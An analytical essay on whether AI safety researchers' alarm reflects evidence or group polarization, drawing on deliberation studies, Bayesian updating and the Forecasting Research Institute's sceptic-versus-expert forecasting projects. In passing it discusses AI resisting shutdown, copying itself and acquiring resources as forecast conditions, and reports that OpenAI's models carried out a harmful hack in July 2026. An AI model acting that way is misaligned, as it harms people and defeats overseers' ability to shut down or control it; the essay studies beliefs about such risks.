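If the same researchers become more worried over several years, selection can't explain the change. They may have learned something new about AI, or they may have talked one another into stronger views. Both processes make members more confident and bring their opinions closer together, so an outsider who sees only growing alarm and agreement can't tell which one happened.

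### What happens when like-minded people talk

Enclave deliberation is discussion among like-minded people who have little contact with anyone else. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how discussion tends to move a group, and each person in it, further in the direction they already leaned.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, describe an experiment with 63 citizens of Colorado. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and people from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, met in separate groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative, so the two cities were further apart. Opinions within each group also became more alike. *When Deliberation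 Produces Extremism* (Schkade et al., 2010) reports that the opinions people gave anonymously shifted too, so they weren't just changing what they said in front of the others.

Selection explains why each group leaned to one side at the start, but not why views shifted, since the experiment compared the same people before and after they talked. However, disputes over affirmative action and civil unions are largely about values, so the experiment is only a partial guide to what happens when people discuss a factual question like the chance of an AI catastrophe.

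In *Extremism and Social Learning* (2007), Glaeser and Sunstein review studies going back to 1961, when James Stoner found that people inclined to take risks became more so after a discussion. Taiwanese participants later moved towards caution on many of the questions where Americans had moved towards risk. In both countries, the best predictor of the direction of a group's shift was its median opinion beforehand. Groups also gave more extreme answers to obscure factual questions, such as how far below sea level the city of Sodom lay. Juries awarding punitive damages often settled on a sum at least as high as any juror had favoured before deliberating.

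Discussion doesn't always polarize a group. Sunstein (2000) notes that the groups in James Fishkin's experiments on public deliberation don't polarize systematically, and attributes this to the materials participants receive, which set out competing claims on each issue. The wiki article *Group polarization* cites two other research teams that found no polarization even in like-minded groups. A safety reading group that reads each paper alongside its best critique is probably closer to Fishkin's setting than to the Colorado experiment.

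### When a group should become more extreme

Five people start with even odds that a training method is dangerous. Each then finds some evidence of danger with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises their probability to 60%. If the five pieces of evidence are independent, their combined likelihood ratio is about 7.6 (1.5 to the fifth power). After they share what they found, all five should be at 88%. If they had all read the same essay, the ratio of 1.5 would count only once and they should stay at 60%.

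| Independent sources behind the five opinions | Credence after a full discussion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 88% |

In the last row, everyone ends up far more confident than anyone was at the start, and nobody has made a mistake. Glaeser and Sunstein give an example with a quantity instead of a probability. Three people are estimating something they expect to be close to zero. Their private measurements are 0, 1 and 2, but the measurements are unreliable, so they estimate 0, 0.2 and 0.4. When they share the measurements, all three should move to about 0.43, which is higher than any of their original estimates. The average measurement is 1, and three measurements justify moving further from zero than a single measurement does.

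Roux and Sobel (2015) studied this more generally in *Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation*. They assume that the group and its members want the same things and decide rationally, but that the group has better information. They find conditions under which the group's best decisions vary more than those its members would make alone. A well-informed group has less reason to stay near the middle than a person who knows little. So rational pooling of information also predicts the pattern in Colorado, where groups became both more extreme and more uniform.

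Pooling evidence doesn't always strengthen a group's initial view. *Information Aggregation and Group Decisions* (Sobel, 2006) shows that individual opinions don't constrain a rational group's decision without assumptions about the information behind them. For example, five people might start out 80% confident that a method is dangerous, and then each find independent, reassuring evidence that lowers their confidence to 60%. They all still think the method is probably dangerous. But if they pool their evidence, their confidence should fall to about 3%, because all five pieces point towards safety.

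Enclave polarization would push these five people's estimates above 60%, because they already lean that way. A group that sometimes becomes less worried after talking is therefore more likely to be pooling information than one that becomes more worried at every meeting. Safety researchers could check this by recording their estimates before and after discussions of reassuring results as well as alarming ones.

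### Counting the same evidence twice

Glaeser and Sunstein doubt that rational pooling explains what happened in Colorado. Most participants had shared much the same influences for years, and few could tell the others anything new about affirmative action or the technicalities of climate change. In other experiments, people became more extreme after learning others' conclusions but not their reasons, even though such agreement adds little evidence when everyone has drawn on the same sources.

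Glaeser and Sunstein suggest that people are often "Credulous Bayesians", who update on what others say as if each opinion were independent and unbiased. Such people make too little allowance for common sources, for the way the group came together, and for speakers who want approval or want to manipulate them. Glaeser and Sunstein regard this as a sensible shortcut in daily life, where most people who recommend a restaurant or mention that it is raining are sharing real information.

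Their model shows how badly the shortcut can fail. Suppose everyone in a group has read the same report about some quantity, and the report's typical error is as large as that of their prior expectations. The members then share their opinions, and each treats the others' as new evidence.

| People in the group | Expected squared error if they count the report once | Expected squared error if they count it once per person | Error they think they have |
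|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

Someone who hadn't read the report would have an expected squared error of 1. As the group grows, its members become more certain, while their accuracy gets closer to that of people who haven't read it. This is an extreme case, and Glaeser and Sunstein prove that larger groups are less accurate only if people neglect common sources badly enough and those sources account for enough of the error. If people allow for common sources nearly correctly, larger groups are more accurate.

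Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people double-count information even when they know exactly where it comes from. Participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw the first computer's estimate and three averages, each of the first estimate and one of the others. This second group could recover the original four estimates with simple arithmetic, so both groups had the same information.

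| One of the ten tasks | Numbers participants saw | Their average | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent estimates | 12, 9, 10, 0 | 7.75 | 8 |
| Overlapping estimates | 12, 10.5, 11, 6 | 9.9 | 9.1 |

The best answer in both cases was 7.75. People who saw the overlapping numbers gave too much weight to the 12, which was part of every number they saw. The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks, in the direction double counting would produce. On a scale from 0 (fully corrected for the overlap) to 1 (ignored it), Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.68 with overlapping numbers and 0.05 with independent ones. Most people were close to one end or the other. Tripling the rewards made no difference.

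The mistake nearly disappeared when there were only two computers and one average. It also became rare when the same participants worked with both formats, which drew their attention to the overlap. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that most people can do the arithmetic but don't notice that they need to. This suggests that before a discussion, each member of a research group should list the papers, experiments and conversations behind her estimate, and the group should cross out the duplicates. If the members then become much more confident than the remaining items justify, something other than evidence has influenced them.

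The safety field seems to be at considerable risk of double counting. A researcher might meet one argument in a book, again in a podcast and a third time from a colleague who heard the podcast. These repetitions would be harder to disentangle than the numbers in the Bonn experiment. Double counting makes people overconfident in whatever view the shared source supports, whether or not that view is alarming, so critics who keep hearing the same objection from one another will also become too confident.

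Some evidence suggests that repetition alone hasn't driven the field's opinions about the size of the risk. Years of double counting should have made those opinions more uniform, yet the estimates in Bensinger's survey varied enormously. At the Harvard event, newcomers to the arguments often raised their estimates but self-described experts didn't, which looks more like learning than reassurance from a sympathetic crowd. However, the numbers are small, and listening to a talk is different from spending years among colleagues. Double counting could also have inflated the belief that the danger is serious, on which the field agrees much more closely than on the size of the risk.

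### Predicting one's own change of mind

The rule that a rational person's expected future credence equals her present one applies to conversations as well as to experiments. Consider one of the five people who reached 60% on independent evidence. She knows that each of the others has found something that points to the truth 60% of the time, but not which way it points. This is what she should expect from the discussion:

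| How many of the other four found evidence of danger | Probability | Her credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 23% |
| 1 | 23.0% | 40% |
| 2 | 34.6% | 60% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 77% |
| 4 | 8.8% | 88% |

Her average credence afterwards, weighted by these probabilities, is exactly 60%. An observer who has seen all five estimates and knows they rest on independent evidence can predict that she will move to 88%. So a psychologist's success in forecasting which way groups will move doesn't show that their members are irrational, though it would be more worrying if the members could forecast their own shifts.

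Someone about to attend a meeting of safety researchers already knows that most of them will be worried, so she should take any evidence in that fact into account before she goes. Organizers could ask people before a course or retreat what they expect to believe afterwards. Anyone who expects her estimate of the risk to rise a lot either hasn't used some evidence she already has or expects to be swayed by something other than evidence.

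In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies this rule to a pattern he had noticed in himself and others. People try a new, more capable model, such as GPT-4, are impressed, and become much more worried about catastrophe. This makes sense if the model is better than they expected. But Carlsmith had expected rapid improvement and still felt alarmed when he used the latest models. Similarly, a paper in which researchers put 25 AI agents into a simulated town made him feel that he was more likely to be living in a simulation himself, although he had already been confident that somebody would build something like it.

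Carlsmith points out that the rule limits the probability a person can give to becoming much more worried. She should never think there is more than a 50% chance that her credence will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. If her credence were 1% and she thought she had a 60% chance of reaching 2%, her expected future credence would be at least 1.2%, above her current 1%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% but thinks a year in the safety field would probably take her to 5% is breaking the rule, because she should give that rise a probability of at most 20%.

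She could fix this by becoming more worried now, or by deciding that her future alarm would be an overreaction and preparing to resist it. Carlsmith mostly recommends becoming more worried now, because he trusts his gut scepticism about AI less than he used to. Bayes' rule doesn't favour either option, but preparing to resist seems more sensible for people who expect their colleagues' mood to influence them.

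The rule does allow a person to predict the more likely direction of a change, as long as a change in the other direction would be proportionately larger. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely should usually expect to become less worried as evidence comes in, so Carlsmith regards a steady increase in worry as a warning sign. But he describes an important exception. Someone might be 80% sure that human-level AI will arrive by 2040, and think that it would bring a 5% risk of catastrophe. If she sees no risk otherwise, her total estimate is 4%. There is an 80% chance that the AI arrives and her estimate rises to 5%, and a 20% chance that it doesn't and her estimate falls to zero. She will probably become slightly more worried, but the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 4%.

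Kevin Dorst's defence of predictable shifts depends on ambiguous evidence, which leaves a rational person unsure how she should respond to it. In one of his examples, a fair coin decides whether a string of letters and blanks can be completed to make an English word. Someone who finds a word knows there is one, but someone who doesn't can't easily tell whether no word exists or she has missed an obvious one. She may therefore reasonably become only a little less confident that there is a word.

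Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts out 50% confident that a word exists and finds half of the words that do. She then has a 25% chance of becoming certain that there is a word. If failing to find one lowers her credence to 45%, her average credence after the search is about 59%. The search is still worthwhile because it makes her credence more accurate on average. Dorst argues that people who look harder for flaws in arguments they dislike can drift predictably towards their own side in the same way, even though they learn something from each search.

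A Bayesian would reply that someone who finds half of the words should lower her confidence to 33% when she fails, which brings the average back to 50%. Dorst answers that people often can't know what their failure to find something means. Perhaps he is right that a safety researcher who scrutinizes every optimistic argument, and becomes more worried as a result, has done nothing wrong. But an outsider who knows how she chose what to scrutinize should still discount her conclusion. Dorst's argument may show that the people in a polarized group are blameless, but not that their agreement is any more informative.

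### A test for records of forecasts

People rarely write down in advance how they expect their opinions to change. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test that needs only a record of the credences themselves. It measures a person's uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is her credence. This is 0.25 at a credence of 50% and zero when she is certain. For a rational person,

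average sum of squared changes in p = average fall in p(1 − p)

Let p be someone's current credence and q her next one, which on average equals p. The average squared change in her credence is then the average of q² minus p². Her uncertainty is p − p² before the change and q − q² after it, and because q averages p, the average fall in uncertainty is also the average of q² minus p². The two averages are therefore equal, so someone who keeps changing her mind without becoming more certain is probably overreacting, and someone who becomes very certain while hardly changing her mind is probably not responding to evidence as she should.

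Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of some event at 20%, then 30%, 25% and 40%:

| Change | Squared change | Fall in p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 0.0100 | −0.0500 |
| 30% to 25% | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |
| 25% to 40% | 0.0225 | −0.0525 |
| Total | 0.0350 | −0.0800 |

A rational person can easily change her credence and end up less certain than she began, because her squared change in credence equals the fall in her uncertainty only on average. Suppose a forecaster at 20% is about to see a result that will take her to either 40% or zero, with equal probability. If she goes to 40%, her squared change exceeds the fall in her uncertainty by 0.12 (the fall is negative here, since her uncertainty rises). If she goes to zero, it falls short by 0.12. Either outcome looks like a mistake on its own, but the differences average to zero.

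Under Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound, a rational person who starts at 20% has at most a 5% chance of making squared changes to her estimate that add up to 3.2 or more before she learns the answer. She would have to move between 20% and 40% eighty times to reach 3.2. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using the test on collections of many forecasts only if the squared changes add up to at least 3, which would take about 86 records like the one in the table.

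A 2019 version of their paper applies the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' credences moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. In a large sports betting market, movement and gains in certainty were nearly equal. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) report that people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Someone who follows AI through small daily news items might therefore change her mind too much from day to day and too little when a decisive result arrives.

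The test isn't ideal for detecting enclave polarization, because it detects drift towards or away from 50% rather than drift towards one answer. If a group talks itself from 20% to 40% without evidence, the test registers too much movement, but if it talks itself from 60% to 80% in the same way, the test registers too little. In a large collection of forecasts, the two could cancel out. A more direct check is whether forecasters' estimates of danger rise on average across many separate questions. If they do, and the questions don't all depend on the same surprise, the forecasters are making a predictable mistake.

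Augenblick and Rabin's data concern geopolitics, baseball and other sports, but some records on AI would also be suitable. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus keep dated probabilities for yes-or-no questions about AI, many of which are settled within a year or two. An investigator would need individual forecasters' histories, because a crowd's average can also change when people join or leave. Forecasts of the year human-level AI will arrive are much less useful. Augenblick and Rabin show that if we don't know how uncertain a person was at each point, any sequence of her estimates of a quantity, however erratic, could be rational. The same problem affects the Forecasting Research Institute's ratings of how important AI will be by 2040.

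The test can be applied to estimates of catastrophe because they are probabilities, and it doesn't require anyone to know whether the catastrophe happens. The 89 people at the Harvard event each gave such an estimate twice, so the test could be applied to their answers, but they all heard the same talk. If it contained one surprising and alarming fact, all 89 could rationally have become more worried at once, and their answers would provide little more evidence about how people update than those of one careful listener. The same would be true of a hundred safety researchers who revised their estimates of extinction after the release of GPT-4. To find out whether the field's members talk one another into alarm, an investigator would do better to track their estimates on dozens of unrelated short-term questions, such as whether a given model will pass a given safety test, and check whether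 those estimates keep drifting towards danger before the answers are known.

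## Whether outsiders with the same evidence agree

If evidence explains why safety researchers are worried, it should also worry other people who have seen it. Critics point out that many well-informed people outside the field put the risk far lower, and conclude that something besides evidence must explain the field's agreement. Their argument doesn't show which side is right. It assumes that people with the same evidence should reach the same belief, and that some outsiders have that evidence but don't share the belief.

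The Forecasting Research Institute has run the most direct tests of the second premise, twice bringing together superforecasters and experts worried about AI risk to argue.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and they had incentives to persuade one another as well as to forecast accurately. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median forecasts for AI:

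| By 2100, AI causes | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about every threat, and the gap was widest for AI. Neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups' short-term forecasts were often closer. For example, the experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035.

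Critics doubted that the superforecasters had absorbed the case for AI risk. The blogger Scott Alexander noted that many of them had barely encountered the arguments before, and that they had to discuss AI alongside a dozen other questions. One participant complained that discussion dwindled as the tournament went on, and another saw nobody with much expertise in machine learning. So the tournament shows that outsiders disagreed, but it doesn't establish that they had the same evidence.

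### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

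The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive, and most of them questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Everyone debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarized each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

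Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
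| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |

The odds implied by the two medians differed by a factor of about 330 at the start and 210 at the end. Little of this modest narrowing came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a fact about the past, the rate at which other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typo.

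The journal *Risk Analysis* later published a peer-reviewed article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (volume 45, issue 12), according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

Rosenberg and colleagues also checked whether the two sides had understood each other. At the end, they asked everyone to list the best arguments on both sides, and each side's summary of the other's arguments mostly matched the other's own. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Some participants also complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Still, after 80 hours of work, it is hard to argue that the typical sceptic hadn't heard the case for concern.

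### How much the two sides disagreed about

The sceptics in the 2023 project accepted more of the safety field's shared beliefs than one might expect from their 0.12% estimate of the risk. Their median estimate was a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the mental side of more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work, compared with 88% for the concerned group. Assuming a catastrophe requires such AI, the risk once it arrives was about 0.13% for the sceptics and about 23% for the concerned group, so nearly all their disagreement was about what would happen after that point.

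But the two groups agree less about arrival than they appear to. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, with as much power over people as people now have over other species. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics expected AI that could do most mental work long before they expected AI to have that much power.

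The two sides' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very bad. The forecasts were closer partly because this question covers outcomes less extreme than extinction. But the shorter-term disagreement wasn't only about whether a few people would survive. The sceptics also gave only a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, compared with the concerned group's 32%.

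Several sceptics thought their own estimates alarmingly high. One said that a 1% risk was high from a sceptic's point of view, and another objected to being called a sceptic. Someone with these views could easily sign a statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority.

Informed outsiders therefore disagree with the field about the probability of catastrophe this century, but much less about whether AI is dangerous enough to deserve attention. Safety researchers don't agree with one another about the probability either. The lowest final estimate in the concerned group was 2.4%, only slightly above the highest among the sceptics.

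### Whether the sceptics were a fair test

A superforecaster from the 2022 tournament defended a version of the argument from outsiders in the comments on the institute's summary. The commenter said that if a long, informal argument doesn't persuade careful people with good forecasting records and no stake in the answer, its supporters should suspect that it is weaker than it seems to them. The commenter wasn't claiming that the true risk was one in a thousand, and allowed that outsiders' reactions would count for less if the argument depended on technical knowledge they lacked.

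A participant replied that the organizers had picked these sceptics for their scepticism, so failing to persuade them was much weaker evidence than failing to persuade superforecasters picked at random. The first commenter agreed but noted that the tournament's superforecasters were closer to a random sample and hadn't moved much either. One of the two domain experts on the sceptical side added that the sceptics could have found flaws in their early thinking and raised their estimates by a few points.

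Suppose an outsider thinks that sound arguments would have had a 40% chance of lifting the sceptics' median above 1%, and unsound ones a 5% chance. The median stayed below 1%, which favours the arguments being unsound by a likelihood ratio of 95/60, or about 1.6. If she was 50% confident beforehand that the arguments were sound, she should now be about 39% confident. She would lower that figure further if she thought sound arguments were almost certain to persuade such people, but the history of philosophy gives little support for that.

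### What forecasting records reveal

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, so the institute could compare the groups' accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that actually occurred:

| What AI systems achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
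|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The four results aren't independent, because they all reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models. Counting them as a single surprise gives a likelihood ratio of perhaps 2 to 4 in favour of the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters', compared with about 65 if they were independent.

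The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The typical forecaster in each group did worse than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute also divided participants by accuracy and found no significant correlation between accuracy and views on long-run dangers, including those from AI.

If superforecasters had been much more accurate about AI in the short run, or if the best forecasters in both groups had clustered around a low risk, that would have been a good reason to prefer the outsiders' lower figure. Neither happened, but that gives safety researchers no better claim to be right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that no expert can have a track record on AGI itself, which makes it hard to judge whether experts' probabilities are well calibrated.

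The superforecasters' errors bear on one of the sceptics' reasons. Several sceptics argued that 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous enough to kill everyone, and one said he would see the risk very differently if the question covered the next few centuries. If AI is improving faster than they expected, they should move some of the 30% probability they spread over a thousand years into this century. A sceptic who mainly doubts that AI would ever want to harm people has less reason to change her estimate.

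### What outsiders haven't read

Few outsiders have studied the case for AI risk for 80 hours. Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and asked how well they knew some basic ideas in AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

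People who knew less were less worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than rejecting it.

The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and denying that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. About ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers, most of whom he reached through the fellowship that supported his work, and they rejected the claim that the risks are overstated far more strongly than academics did. If they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did on his five-point scale, and the ratings had a standard deviation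 of 1.3, those ten people alone would produce a correlation of about 0.19, even if knowledge made no difference to anyone else's views.

People may also read about the danger because they are already worried. About 10% of the people Field contacted answered, and those interested in safety may have been more willing to answer.

Field ran a more direct test of the effect of reading. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short passages: the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on the near future, or an ordinary news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. The passages took less than five minutes to read, so we can't infer from this test what a thorough education would do. At the Harvard event described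 in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, an hour of talk and discussion, including counterarguments raised by the moderator, did change newcomers' views, but there was no control group.

Ignorance of the arguments may explain why many machine learning researchers are relaxed about AI, but it doesn't explain the sceptics in the 2023 project, who learned the arguments well enough to restate most of them and still put the risk below 1%. The safety researchers in Field's survey, in turn, knew less than other respondents about some standard machine learning methods, although it isn't obvious that knowing more about those methods would change anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

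### Different starting points

The premise that people with the same evidence should agree depends on their having a common prior, which Aumann's theorem also assumes. The people in the 2023 project may not have had one.

Different priors could account for the entire gap. Suppose a sceptic begins with a credence of 0.01% that AI will cause an existential catastrophe this century, and a worried researcher begins with 2%. Both study all the arguments and experiments and conclude that together these have a likelihood ratio of 12. The sceptic ends at 0.12% and the researcher at about 20%, almost exactly the two groups' final medians. They have responded to the evidence in the same way, and their odds will stay about 200 times apart as long as they interpret new results alike.

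According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics and the concerned group described different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so the sudden end of humanity would be extraordinary. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. Both starting points are generalizations from history, so neither is a prior in the strict sense of a belief held before any evidence. The groups disagree about which part of history AI resembles. There is no long record of species building something more intelligent than themselves, so more data of the usual kind won't settle the disagreement.

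If this explains the gap, the critics are right that evidence alone doesn't explain why some people are worried about AI risk, but it doesn't explain why the sceptics are calm either.

### Trust in long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues also report that the concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting.

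Small differences in how people judge each step can produce a very large difference in the result. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn, such as companies building AI with long-term goals and people failing to notice that those goals are dangerous. Someone who gives each step a 75% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, puts the chance of catastrophe at 24%. Someone who gives each step 25% puts it at 0.1%, though the two would not seem wildly far apart on any one step.

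The two groups also disagreed about which outcome requires a long chain of events. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group said that many would have to go right for it to survive. An outcome will look unlikely to anyone who treats it as the one that needs a special explanation. Arguing about individual steps does little to resolve the disagreement, because the two sides haven't agreed on which steps to count.

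One commenter on the institute's summary suggested that the concerned group relied on long arguments because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can simply point out that nothing like it ever has. The superforecaster who had defended the argument from outsiders replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that people who want the truth should mostly avoid positions that need them.

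Another commenter asked whether the concerned group trusted long arguments on every subject or only on AI. If its members trust them only on AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold. The institute has proposed studying whether people who trust theoretical arguments also trust them in other debates, and whether they forecast more or less accurately. Such a study would help outsiders more than another survey of risk estimates would.

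Selection can also act on this difference. In Trammell's model, people who find one round of an argument unconvincing leave before the next. People who distrust long arguments in general are the most likely to leave, so the safety field would fill with people who trust such arguments. Its members could then be rational, well informed and in agreement, even though equally careful people who distrust long arguments would have reached a much lower estimate.

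### Bias and the opinions of peers

The superforecaster in the online discussion also thought that safety researchers had a stronger personal motive for their view than superforecasters had for theirs. If safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, and trying to save the world can give life great meaning. A superforecaster has little to lose by deciding that the risk is 2% rather than 0.1%. This is a fair reason to discount safety researchers' confidence, but not to assume that they are wrong.

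The sceptics may also be biased. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from geopolitical questions that are settled within a couple of years. The success of the "no change" rule in the tournament suggests that expecting little change works well on many such questions. Forecasters who have learned to do this could also expect too little change in a technology that is developing quickly. The superforecasters' poor forecasts of AI benchmarks fit this explanation, but they don't underestimate every technology, since they were too optimistic about progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture.

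Several people in the concerned group accepted the public response to GPT-4 as good news and lowered their risk estimates. This is some evidence against the harshest account of insiders, that they are determined to stay alarmed, because such people would have found reasons to dismiss the response.

Both groups also relied heavily on people like themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their estimates would change if certain things happened by 2030. Of these questions, the most informative for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The median sceptic's estimate would be 1% if so and 0.02% if not. For the concerned group, the most informative question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates. The median concerned participant's estimate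 would be 6% if so and 32% if not.

The sceptics said it wouldn't affect their views at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. This is less dismissive than it sounds, because someone who already puts the risk at 0.1% has little room to lower that estimate.

Rosenberg and colleagues think people most likely trust their peers because, if people whose judgement they respect have changed their minds, those people have probably learned something surprising. That is sensible for each person, but it can make a group slower to respond to new evidence. If every sceptic waits to see whether the others become worried, the group may not react to a result that would have changed each member's mind individually. The same is true of safety researchers who wait for respected colleagues to become less worried. An investigator could reduce the problem by collecting everyone's new estimates before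 anyone sees the others' answers.

### What a demonstration would change

The sceptics were unimpressed by theory but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them. The following are the median answers on four possible events:

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' chance of it | Sceptics' risk if it happens | Concerned group's chance of it | Concerned group's risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
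| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| At least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence | 14% | 0.15% | 65% | 21% |
| A theoretical solution to alignment that experts chosen by the concerned group accept | 5% | 0.10% | 5% | 2% |
| War between major powers lasting at least a year | 2% | 0.20% | 11.5% | 40% |

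Only the first of the four events would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold. It would hardly change the concerned group's estimate, because they already half expected it. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would do the testing. Peer-reviewed demonstrations would change estimates much less. One sceptic said he had already reviewed a paper claiming to show instrumental convergence and expected more to follow, while a concerned participant thought such results were easy to produce.

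Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning METR's verdict would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Measuring the gap in percentage points makes the sceptics look harder to move than they are. If METR did find those abilities, the sceptics would be at 1% and the concerned group at 25%, still 24 points apart, but the ratio of their odds would fall from about 330 to 33.

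The hack that OpenAI's models carried out in July 2026 is closer to what the sceptics asked for than any theoretical argument, because it happened outside a laboratory and caused real harm. But it doesn't by itself show that AI systems can copy themselves, support themselves and resist being shut down. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% if METR finds all these abilities by 2030, and at 0.1% if it doesn't. If news of the hack raises her probability of that finding from 1% to 30% and doesn't otherwise change her view of the risk, her overall estimate of catastrophe should rise from about 0.1% to 0.37% (0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 0.1%).

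So a sceptic could respond exactly as she had said she would and still appear not to have changed her mind. A survey whose lowest answer is "under 5%", like the one at Harvard, would not record the change. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters gave its second set of answers in April and May 2026, before the hack, and those answers concerned AI's importance rather than its danger. A better test would be to ask the 2023 sceptics for exact probabilities again and compare these with how they said such evidence would change their estimates.

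People may also disagree about what the incident was. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants may have imagined different things when they answered. A worried researcher asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down might picture it defying a government, while a sceptic might picture a harmless case that only technically counts. Likewise, a sceptic can see a break-in by AI models as an ordinary security failure, and a safety researcher can see it as the start of what she has long predicted. The participants in the 2023 project have less freedom than most people to interpret the incident to fit their views, because three years before it they wrote down how much specific events would change their estimates.
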